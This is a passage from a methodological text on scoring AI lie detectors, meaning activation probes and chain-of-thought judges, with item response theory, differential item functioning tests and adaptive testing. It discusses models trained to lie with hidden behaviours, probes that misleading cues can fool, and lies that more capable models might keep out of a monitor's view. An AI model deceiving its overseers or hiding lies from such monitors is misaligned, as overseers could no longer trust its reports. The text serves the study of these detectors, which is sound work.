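If the tests reject a single skill, it is natural to report a profile for each detector, with a separate skill estimate and margin of error for each kind of lie. Profiles exaggerate differences when each estimate rests on few items. Pulling each estimate towards the detector's overall level reduces this exaggeration, using the same precision weighting that combines a lie's estimated difficulty with the difficulty predicted from its features.

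Someone who has to choose one detector still needs a single number, weighted for a stated use. Averaging predicted catch rates is better than averaging skills, because units of θ₁ and θ₂ aren't comparable. If a company expects 70% of the lies it faces to be denials and 30% fabrications, detector R from the earlier example would catch 77% of them and detector S 61%. If the shares were reversed, S would lead by the same margin.

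EleutherAI and Natarajan and colleagues both recommend exploring another option, which is to use several specialised detectors together. The combination needs its own score, because the detectors' false alarms add up. Five detectors that each flag 1% of honest transcripts would together flag 4.9% if their errors were independent. To keep the total at 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.2% of honest transcripts, so it would catch fewer lies.

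If the right weights are uncertain, it is again useful to report the weights at which two detectors tie. For a user concerned only with false claims about the model itself and wrong answers to hazardous questions, the knowledge direction has a higher average AUROC than the role-play direction only if the wrong answers get more than about 70% of the weight.

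## Finding items that favour one kind of detector

Two types of detector can have the same overall skill but do badly on different lies. If the subject model plans a lie openly in its chain of thought, a judge that reads the reasoning should catch it easily, while a probe may do no better on it than on any other lie. Psychometricians say an item has differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal skill from different groups have different chances of getting it right. If a test has enough items that favour judges, a judge could outscore a probe that would otherwise win.

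No published study seems to have tested lie detectors for DIF. DIF tests were developed for exams, and their closest application in AI safety is a study of how language models refuse harmful requests.

### Differences in skill and differences in the item

Suppose a lie has difficulty 1, the average judge has a skill of 2 and the average probe has a skill of 0 (all invented numbers). Under the Rasch model, the average judge has a 73% chance of catching the lie and the average probe 27%. Psychometricians call this raw gap "impact". It isn't DIF, because a probe with a skill of 2 would also have a 73% chance. Now suppose instead that a judge and a probe both have a skill of 1, but the judge has a 73% chance and the probe 50%. The lie then has difficulty 0 for judges and 1 for probes, so it has DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, sum up this distinction as the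 need to "compare the comparable".

Raw gaps between groups can be a poor guide to DIF. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, analyses a maths test of 31 questions taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On question 8, 54.6% of boys and 47.0% of girls answered correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant among pupils with similar total scores. On question 12, girls led by only 3.1 percentage points, but the question was one of three with more than negligible DIF.

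The advantage can also reverse as ability increases. If weak judges beat weak probes on an item but strong probes beat strong judges, the curves for the two groups cross. This is called non-uniform DIF, and many DIF tests are poor at finding it.

For lie detection, the obvious comparison is between probes and judges. The analyst can also usefully compare detectors tuned on prompted lies with those tuned on trained lies, and judges that read the chain of thought with those that read only the reply. The groups should be chosen before looking at the results, since some way of dividing the detectors will nearly always produce a difference. The groups also need to overlap in skill, because if every judge is better than every probe, there are no probes and judges of equal skill to compare.

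Differences in threshold can look like differential item functioning (DIF), because a group of detectors that flags transcripts more freely will seem to have an advantage on most lies and a disadvantage on most honest transcripts. Testing for DIF only on lies, with all detectors set to the same false-positive rate, avoids most of this problem.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

A widely used test for DIF comes from a method that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) described its use on exam questions. The analyst sorts the test takers into bands of similar skill, compares the two groups within each band, and pools the results.

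In this invented example, 30 judges and 30 probes have each classified the same lie, with ten of each in every band:

| Skill band | Judges right | Judges wrong | Probes right | Probes wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.9 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 6 to 4 for judges and 3 to 7 for probes, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of judges right and wrong in a band, *C* and *D* the numbers of probes right and wrong, and *N* the total. The common odds ratio is

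α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = (2.10 + 2.00 + 1.35) / (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.35) = 3.76

so a judge's odds of catching this lie are nearly four times those of a probe in the same band.

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst works out how many judges would be right if the type of detector made no difference. Nine of the 20 detectors in the low band are right, so 4.5 of them should be judges. The expected numbers in the other bands are 6.5 and 8, which makes 19 in total, compared with the 23 observed. The variance of the count in each band is the product of the numbers of judges, probes, right answers and wrong answers, divided by N²(N − 1). Added over the bands, it comes to 3.34. The test statistic is then

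χ² = (|23 − 19| − 0.5)² / 3.34 = 3.67

This is just below 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

Subtracting 0.5 is a standard correction used because counts are whole numbers. Without it, the statistic is 4.79 and the result is significant. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, also calculated without the correction, runs from about 1.1 to 12, so the judges' advantage on this lie could be anywhere from very small to very large. Even if the true odds ratio were 3.8, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about half the time.

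The calculation also assumes that all 60 detectors are independent. If they were really 30 detectors, each entered twice under different names, the correct statistic would be about 1.3. Real studies of lie detectors include far fewer than 60.

The testing organisation ETS grades DIF by both size and significance. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives the thresholds on the logarithmic scale used for Rasch difficulties. An item is in category C, the most serious, if the difference is at least 0.64 and significantly greater than 0.43. It is in category B if the difference is at least 0.43 and significantly different from zero, and in category A, "negligible", otherwise. The invented lie has a difference of ln 3.76, or 1.32, which is about twice the size needed for category C, but it falls into category A because the difference isn't significant by the corrected test. With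 small groups, a "negligible" grade may mean only that there is too little evidence. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

### Logistic regression and tests on many items

Logistic regression can use each detector's estimated skill directly, without bands:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

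*P* is the chance of a correct answer, and *G* is 1 for a judge and 0 for a probe. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a judge and a probe of equal skill have the same chance of answering correctly. If only β₃ is zero, one group has the same advantage at every level of skill. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with skill. Briggs tests these possibilities by fitting the model with θ alone, then adding *G*, then adding θG, and checking whether each addition significantly improves the fit.

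This method gives a β₂ of 1.32 and a chi-square of 5.2 for the invented lie, with the three bands in place of θ and no β₃ term. The same 60 verdicts give a significant result on this test but not on the corrected Mantel-Haenszel test, so neither result is strong evidence.

Using θ directly avoids the false DIF that wide bands can produce. If the judges in a band have an average skill 0.6 higher than the probes', an item with no DIF will show an odds ratio of about e^0.6, or 1.8. But when groups are small, every judge may catch a lie that every probe misses, and the logistic regression estimate of β₂ is then infinite without a penalty or a prior.

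Testing hundreds of items for DIF produces false alarms. Among 400 lies with no DIF, about 20 would be significant at the 5% level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report by the American testing company ACT, similarly notes that if a DIF test flags only about 5% of the items on an exam, many of the flags could be errors.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the chi-square cutoff for 400 lies from 3.84 to 14.7. With the same success rates as in the example, the invented lie would pass this cutoff only with about 200 detectors. A search through individual lies can therefore detect only extreme differences with the detectors now available.

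Pooling lies that share a feature is more practical. An analyst could add a term to the Rasch model for one combination of detector and lie:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b + δ · judge · visible

The δ term applies only when a judge classifies a lie that is visible in the chain of thought. Data from every judge and every such lie help estimate this single number, so the estimate can be fairly precise, at least for the detectors in the study.

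### Biased items in the matching score

Any DIF test needs a fair measure of skill, but that measure usually comes from the same set of items. Suppose half the lies in a set are one unit easier for judges than for probes, and the other half are neutral. A Rasch model that ignores detector type will overestimate the judges' skill relative to the probes' by about half a unit. When judges and probes are then matched on estimated skill, the biased lies will seem to favour judges by half a unit, and the neutral ones will seem to favour probes by half a unit. The estimated difference between the two halves is still the correct one unit, but the analysis wrongly attributes half of it to the neutral lies.

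If every lie is one unit easier for judges, their estimated skill rises by one unit and no lie shows any DIF. We can't distinguish this from a real difference in skill using the answers alone, as Briggs points out for exams in general.

One partial remedy is to remove the flagged items from the matching score, re-estimate skill, and repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing. Zwick found that this refinement helps when most of the DIF favours one group, but can make DIF detection worse when the DIF is balanced between groups. She advises refining if nothing is known about the likely pattern. Refinement will not help if most of the items are biased in the same direction, because the few neutral items will then look unusual.

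DIF can be common enough for this to matter. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the difficulty of benchmark questions in English and in other languages. After the scales were aligned using anchor items, 48.3% of the questions in one maths benchmark and 31.8% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty, on average across languages. The paper compares versions of a question, not types of test taker, but its results show that an analyst shouldn't assume DIF affects only a few items.

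For lie detectors, the best solution is to match on a separate set of items that favours neither judges nor probes. Such a set may be hard to find because the two use very different evidence. An analyst can at least try several candidate sets and report whether the same lies appear to favour one kind of detector each time.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for DIF in the HELM Safety leaderboard to find out whether its data measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets seemed suitable, but the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on three, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items consist of 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

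A single skill did not explain the answers well. On held-out answers, the best one-skill model had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with a separate skill for each type of request. Copyright items stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends on memorisation as well as willingness to comply. After the researchers removed those items, a second skill still improved predictions slightly, reducing the penalty from 0.293 to 0.278.

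They then used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of ability. To allow for the number of items, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff. If there were no DIF, the chance of one or more false flags would be about 5%.

| Matching score | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
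|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 |
| Three scores, by type of request | 1 | 2 |
| Seven scores, by subject | 2 | 5 |

Both flags that remained in the Mantel-Haenszel test with seven scores were for cybercrime items, as were four of the five flags in the logistic test.

The researchers also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 78% of the items and the open ones 51%, but no item was flagged under any of the scores. This is an example of impact without detectable DIF, since the closed models did much better overall but no item was found to favour them beyond what their higher ability would predict.

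OpenAI and Anthropic models may still behave differently, even though the number of flags fell from 13 to one. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing direct requests, the other's are better at refusing to copy protected text, and their total scores are equal. If the analyst matches models on the total, direct requests will seem to favour one developer and copyright requests the other. If the analyst matches them separately on each type of request, the flags will disappear, but the developers will still differ in their separate scores. Stewart and colleagues warn that their separate scores can absorb real differences because they come from the same items under test.

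A less strict cutoff also suggests that some differences remained. When the researchers tested each item separately at the 5% level, they flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores (27, 16 and 7). Chance alone should produce only about 20 across the three scores. However, models from one developer share training methods, so they are not independent, which could inflate the count.

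The grading could also contribute to DIF. An answer passed only if both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave it full marks, and both graders were among the 81 models tested. If GPT-4o judged the style of OpenAI models' refusals more leniently on certain items, those items would show DIF even if other models' refusals were equally good. There is no direct evidence that GPT-4o did this.

A study of lie detectors could follow the same steps, estimating a separate skill for each kind of lie before testing for DIF. It should report the average skill of judges and of probes on each kind of lie, alongside the number of flagged items. Otherwise, if probes were worse than judges at detecting false denials, for example, a reader who saw few flagged items could wrongly conclude that the two did not differ.

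### Probes that track something other than truth

Von Klinski and colleagues took a more direct approach. They chose features that often accompany true answers, built sets of items in which those features accompany false answers, and tested which probes failed. This method can show that a probe relies on a misleading cue, and it doesn't require dozens of other detectors for comparison.

In the likelihood set, the prompt is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and most of the answers in the earlier rounds are wrong. By the final question, the false answer is more probable than the true one. In the persona set, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but doesn't require the subject model to express that belief. In the compliance set, the prompt requires a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is given as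 "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false answer as "[11]", which follows it. The likelihood and persona sets have 200 examples each and the compliance set has 400, with equal numbers of true and false answers.

The next table shows the AUROCs of five earlier probes and the researchers' new probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives results on another set, in which true and false answers both follow a prompt to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

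| Probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo recipe) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat lies | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
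| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

On this model, every earlier probe had an AUROC below 0.4 on at least one of the first three sets. The new probe was trained partly on questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that truth and compliance conflicted. Its perfect scores on the three sets are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers say. Its result under the shared persona prompt is more informative, because it scored 0.976 while the similar probe trained on true and false statements scored 0.885.

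Cues that lower a detector's score on these sets can raise it on ordinary test sets. When each persona answer followed its own prompt and each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt, the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs on average, so a detector that measured only probability would choose correctly between the two answers that often.

These results identify items that would probably produce DIF, though they don't test for it, since nobody matched the probes on skill and the study included no judges. A judge can calculate 7 + 6 and ignore the brackets, so the compliance items are likely to favour judges over most of these probes. The false answers are also unusual lies, because the researchers inserted both answers into the conversation instead of having the subject model generate them.

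The shared persona prompt raises a different problem, because whether a statement is a lie depends on whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model believes as an ordinary assistant. Their reason is safety, since a user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a part. Under that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. If the character's beliefs counted instead, it would lie by saying the Earth is round.

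The Did-You-Lie probe may be following the character's beliefs. On Gemma 4 31B it scored at least 0.99 on all three sets of misleading cues, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so it usually gave true answers the higher lie score. The researchers take this as evidence of other misleading cues they haven't identified, but a detector of insincerity would also be expected to produce this result. Such items would have large DIF in a comparison between this probe and one that tracks factual truth, and which probe they favoured would depend on how deception is defined.

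Inserting answers the model had not written does not explain the low scores. When the researchers placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt on Llama, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the persona prompt.

### Lies selected for visible reasoning

The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie probably favour judges for two reasons. First, they generated the training transcripts with system prompts that described each hidden behaviour, and the prompts for the gender and maths behaviours told the model to reason about them explicitly but keep them out of its reply. Second, they kept only lies where the reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge reads this reasoning, but the Apollo probe skips it.

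The resulting advantage can reverse a ranking. The invented judge from earlier catches 90% of the 60 lies visible in the chain of thought and 20% of the other 40. A probe, also invented, catches 65% of each group.

| Detector | All 100 lies | The 60 visible lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 62% | 90% |
| Probe | 65% | 65% |

A test set that contains only the visible lies makes the judge look far better than the probe, although the probe catches more lies overall. A test for DIF within that set would not detect the problem. Every lie in the set favours the judge by the same amount, so the advantage raises the judge's estimated ability instead of appearing as DIF.

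Published results don't show how much of the judge's real lead comes from selection. The judge may not need models trained to lie, since it had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.90 on a model that was only prompted to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. But the prompt again told the model to reason openly about what it was hiding, so the judge had the same help.

Selection may also inflate the probes' scores. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that lies one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect. If so, the published scores could be too high for every detector, and the gap between judges and probes would be less biased than the judges' scores.

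*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, offers a way to measure this kind of bias. It used models from five families to help select grammar items, and all five families also appeared on its leaderboard. For each family, it rescored every model on items selected without using that family's models, then compared the change in the family's average score with the change for all the other models. The difference was −0.014 for OpenAI and +0.022 for Google, both smaller than the sampling noise.

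For lie detectors, the equivalent would be a second set of lies that researchers confirm without reading the chain of thought, such as lies about a fact planted in a system prompt that the judge can't see. Researchers could use separate runs to confirm that the model uses the fact correctly. Suppose judges' average balanced accuracy falls from 0.85 on the original set to 0.70 on the new one, while probes' falls from 0.60 to 0.57 (invented figures). The new lies are a little harder for both, but judges lose 0.12 more than probes. That difference would be an estimate of the advantage judges gained from how the original lies were selected, provided that the two sets are otherwise similar.

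Running the same judge with and without the chain of thought takes less work, but it measures how much the judge relies on the reasoning, not how often that reasoning would reveal lies outside the test set.

### When to drop an item

DIF alone is not a reason to delete an item. An item can favour one group because it requires a real ability that the group has, such as reading a model's reasoning. If a company will have access to the chain of thought when it monitors its model, it can use the judge's advantage on lies visible there, and deleting those items would lead it to underestimate the judge.

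Deleting such items automatically would also make the comparison circular. If an analyst removes every lie on which judges beat probes of the same estimated skill, then estimates skill again and repeats the process, judges will lose their advantage whether or not it was real.

The case for deleting an item is stronger when the advantage comes from how the test was built, for example when a threat that a judge can see appears only in the prompts for lies. The analyst should first try to repair the item, perhaps by adding the same threat to the matching honest item, and should delete it if no repair is possible. According to Briggs, ETS similarly bans the use of items in its most serious category of DIF unless content experts can justify them.

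Lies with visible reasoning fall between these cases. They are legitimate items, but a set that contains only such lies gives them too much weight. The right correction is to add lies without visible reasoning and weight the two groups by how often each is likely to occur in use. In the invented example, the judge and the probe tie when 64% of lies have visible reasoning. If only 30% do, the judge catches 41% of all lies and the probe still catches 65%.

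Nobody knows the real share, and it may change. Cooney and colleagues did not tell their subject models to hide lies from a reader of the chain of thought, and more capable models may become better at this. It is therefore safer to report the judge's catch rate on each group separately, and the share at which the detectors tie.

The sets that von Klinski and colleagues built also belong in a separate report. Few real conversations will depend on the shape of a pair of brackets, so averaging these items into a main score would give an odd cue too much influence. But many real lies may follow an instruction, such as a company's order to deny that its product has a fault. A probe that treats compliance as a sign of honesty could miss these lies, and users should know that before choosing it.

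How much a biased item matters also depends on the rest of the set. If bias makes judges 20 percentage points more likely to catch each of 40 lies in a set of 400, their average catch rate rises by only 2 points. That could change the winner when judges and probes score about the same, but not when they are 15 points apart. If another 40 lies favour probes by the same amount, the effects cancel when the averages are compared. An analyst can calculate the ranking with and without the disputed items, and needs to resolve the dispute only if the winner changes.

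## Choosing and writing the most informative items

How much a lie helps compare detectors depends on how skilled they are. Item information measures this contribution. Analysts of AI benchmarks use it mainly to shorten tests, but in lie detection it may be more useful for deciding which lies to write.

### Item information

In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the detector's chance of a correct answer. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5, because the detector's answer is then hardest to predict.

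If a detector has θ = 2 and the lies have *a* = 1.5, a lie whose difficulty matches the detector's ability (*b* = 2) gives P = 0.50 and information of 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56. An easy lie (*b* = 0) gives P = 0.95 and information of only 0.10. The standard error is 1/√(total information), so it is about 0.30 with twenty matched lies and 0.70 with twenty easy ones. It would take 111 easy lies to reach the same standard error as twenty matched ones.

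Because the information formula squares an item's discrimination, *a*, a few items with high discrimination can give more information than many with low discrimination, though only over a narrow range of skill. One item in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a discrimination of about 2.45. At a skill level equal to its difficulty, it gives as much information as six items of the same difficulty with *a* = 1, but two units away it gives less than half as much as one of them.

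A guessing floor also reduces an item's information. When a detector has to pick the lie out of a pair, the floor is 0.5 and many correct answers are lucky guesses. At θ = *b*, an item with *a* = 1.5 then gives 0.19 units of information, compared with 0.56 if there were no floor.

### Where a test cannot tell detectors apart

Summing the items' information at each skill level gives an information curve for the whole test. Suppose a test has 80 easy lies with *b* = −2 and 20 hard ones with *b* = 3, all with *a* = 1.5 (invented figures). The last column shows how far apart in skill two detectors near each level would have to be for the test to separate them at the 5% significance level.

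| Skill | Total information | Standard error | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 45.0 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 27.0 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 8.6 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The test measures skill least precisely around θ = 1. Detectors with skills of 0.5 and 1.5 would catch about 79 and 81 of the 100 lies, so they would look almost equal. On lies with difficulty *b* = 1, they would catch 32% and 68%. Adding 20 more easy lies would lower the standard error at θ = 1 only from 0.50 to 0.47, while adding 20 lies with *b* = 1 would lower it to 0.26.

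*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* gives a more pessimistic account of such gaps, in which a system can improve only on items within one band of difficulty. If the benchmark has no items in that band, the improvement can go undetected however often the test is repeated. Under an item response model, a rise in skill always improves performance a little on easier and harder items too, so a gap reduces precision but never hides the change completely. The pessimistic account seems more realistic for lie detectors, since a new probe may well improve on only one kind of lie.

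### An adaptive test in three steps

An adaptive test picks each item based on the answers so far. It needs a bank of items with known difficulties. In this invented example, the bank has lies at every half unit of difficulty, all with *a* = 1.5. The analyst's prior for the detector's skill is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Step | Difficulty of the lie | Result | New skill estimate | Standard error |
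|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Caught | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1 | Caught | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2 | Missed | 1.34 | 0.83 |

At each step, the program chooses the lie that gives the most information at the current estimate, which here is the lie with the difficulty closest to that estimate. The fourth lie would have a difficulty of 1.5. The program stops when the standard error falls below a preset limit. A limit of 0.30 requires a total information of about 11, so the test needs at least 20 lies.

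A fixed short test gives every detector the same items. With four lies at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard error for a detector with θ = 2 would be 0.49, and reaching 0.30 would take about 55 lies. But if all the detectors have skills between 1 and 2, a fixed set of 20 lies with *b* = 1.5 gives a standard error of at most 0.32, so choosing items adaptively would reduce the error very little. A fixed test also lets the analyst compare two detectors' verdicts lie by lie.

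Most lie detectors produce scores rather than verdicts, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores. An analyst using it would still have to account for differences in scale and response bias between detectors.

### Short tests for safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have done the most thorough work on short tests in AI safety. Their study of 192 models covers eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, health requests whose harm depends on context, and truthfulness.

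The researchers first asked how many abilities the benchmarks measure. They ran a separate two-parameter fit for each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates, and then looked for fewer underlying factors using the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Some criteria favoured two factors rather than three, so the researchers treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion.

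They then built a fixed 25-item test for each factor, using 75 items in total, less than 2% of the suite. To check these tests, they chose items using three-quarters of the models and predicted the remaining models' full scores, repeating this over 20 random splits. They compared these predictions with those from random sets of items of the same size and mix.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
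|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The gain is clear for the first two factors and negligible for the third. Random items do surprisingly well throughout.

Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random selection when they were very short. With about ten items, they estimated scores on three individual benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did, and their rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to 4–21%. With 50 items, random selection recovered the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

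Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gained more from reversing the scores on one benchmark than from any method of choosing items. That benchmark contains harmless requests and gives higher scores for answering, while most of the others give higher scores for refusing, so averaging them cancels out part of the signal. Reversing it raised the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full average from 0.65 to 0.82. Lie detection has a similar conflict between lies and honest transcripts, so an analyst should decide how to score the two classes before trying to choose efficient items.

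### How much comes from adapting

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the benefit of choosing items adaptively from the benefit of scoring them with an item response model. They estimated item parameters from 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and how much its score varied between neighbouring points in training. Lower values are better on both measures.

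| Measure | Items | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, the adaptive method did better on both measures than random sampling with fifty times as many items. But most of the improvement in rank distance came from the scoring, which works with any items of known difficulty. Choosing items adaptively mainly made the results steadier. Hofmann and colleagues also tried ending the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. Under this rule, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

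Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, worked with more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 items, an average of 41 adaptive items gave a mean error in ability of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The advantage was smaller for predicting plain accuracy. On WinoGrande, 70 adaptive items gave an error of 0.048, compared with 0.049 for 100 random items. Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80% or more on safety benchmarks wherever a short test could closely reproduce the full ranking.

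All these studies use far more test takers than are available in lie detection, and most evaluate a short test by how well it reproduces the scores from the long one. If the full set of lies is unrepresentative, a short test that reproduces its scores will be too.

### Cheap verdicts and expensive lies

The savings also matter less for lie detectors, because running a linear probe on a stored transcript and its activations takes almost no compute. Producing and verifying a lie takes much more work, because researchers have to establish what the subject model believed.

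Suppose verifying a lie costs $20 of a reader's time and one verdict from a judge costs 2 cents (invented figures). Verifying 1,000 lies costs $20,000, and running a judge on all of them costs $20. An adaptive test of 50 lies would reduce the cost of judging to $1. That saves $19, less than the cost of verifying one lie, and the analyst still has to verify all 1,000 lies before the adaptive test can select from them.

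Short tests would be worthwhile for developers who want to check an expensive detector after every change. If a judge writes a long chain of thought and costs $1 per verdict, the same test saves $950 each time. Asking the subject model 48 follow-up questions per transcript can also be expensive. For probes and cheap judges, the analyst should run every item and use item information to decide what to write next.

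### Predicting difficulty from text

Writing items to a target difficulty would be easier if one could predict an item's difficulty before running any detectors on it. Truong, Tu and colleagues tried this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), using 172 language models and more than 217,000 questions from 22 datasets. They used Llama 3 8B to convert each question into 4,096 numbers and fitted a linear formula that predicts Rasch difficulty from them. The predicted difficulties accounted for the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated question by question.

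They then trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty was to the target. In use, the model wrote 64 candidates and the program kept the one closest to the target. The average difference between the predicted and requested difficulty was 0.12 on training data and 0.15 on test data. These averages don't show that the questions were really that hard, because the difficulty was predicted rather than measured. A generator trained this way may learn to exploit the formula's mistakes.

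In a further experiment, this time with real answers, Truong and colleagues generated new questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and ran 35 models on them. For the eight models held out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions, but with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The researchers recommend that experts review generated questions.

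Adaptive testing also works better with a larger bank of questions. In simulations, it needed 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. On AIR-Bench, it reached that reliability with 31 questions from a bank of 5,236. It could not do so with 31 questions from a much smaller bank, which had too few questions at the right difficulty.

Predicting an item's difficulty from its text may work less well for lies. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their wording have had limited success. A transcript's wording might indicate how hard the transcript is for a judge, which reads the same words. It probably indicates much less about how hard the transcript is for a probe, because two replies with identical wording can have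 quite different activations.

### Writing lies for a gap in difficulty

Suppose an analyst wants to fill the gap at difficulty 1 in the invented test. This is easier if the task has an adjustable setting, because the analyst can change the setting, see how detectors respond, and adjust it again.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, built a task of this kind. The subject model reads a list of who can contact whom and says whether one person can reach another through a chain of 3 to 80 people. In some versions a link is missing, so the answer is no. A follow-up question covers a shorter stretch around the same missing link. Wu and colleagues count it as deceptive behaviour when the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. This behaviour appeared at 20 people in the stronger models they examined closely and at 5 in a weaker one, phi-4. In phi-4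 it became less common on very long chains because the model resorted to guessing.

This task shows how an adjustable setting works, but it would be a poor source of labelled lies because a model may lose track of a long chain by honest mistake and then notice the missing link in a short one. Wu and colleagues accept that the contradiction alone doesn't prove deception, so they combine it with a measure of whether the model's errors lean in one direction. Chain length also controls how hard the question is for the subject model, but not necessarily how hard any resulting lie is for a detector to catch.

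A setting that controls difficulty for detectors has to change the evidence they use. One option is to vary the amount of true text around a lie. If a 20-token lie scores 2 points higher per token than honest text, it raises the Apollo probe's average by 2 when it stands alone, but by only 0.2 in a 200-token reply. The lie should be harder to detect in the longer reply, though not ten times harder, because averaging over more tokens also reduces noise. A judge that checks each sentence may be almost unaffected, so the analyst should test the setting on several types of detector. The honest twin needs the same amount of extra text.

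In a hypothetical pilot, lies surrounded by two true sentences have an average difficulty of −0.4, and lies surrounded by eight have an average of 2.0. A straight line between these points reaches the target difficulty of 1.0 at about five and a half sentences, so the analyst surrounds each new lie with five or six true sentences. If the difficulty of individual lies varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8, slightly fewer than half of the new lies will fall within 0.5 of the target. The rest are still useful, but the analyst has to run the detectors on all the new lies to measure their difficulty.

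Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, automated a search like this for ordinary language models. Their program combines a simple request with features that make it harder, such as extra constraints on the answer, and looks for combinations that the model passes about half the time. It scores each attempt as

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where *p* is the pass rate. An item passed half the time scores 1, and one passed 90% of the time scores 0.2. The program tries successful ingredients more often, then runs a fixed panel of nine reference models on the new items to place them on the existing scale.

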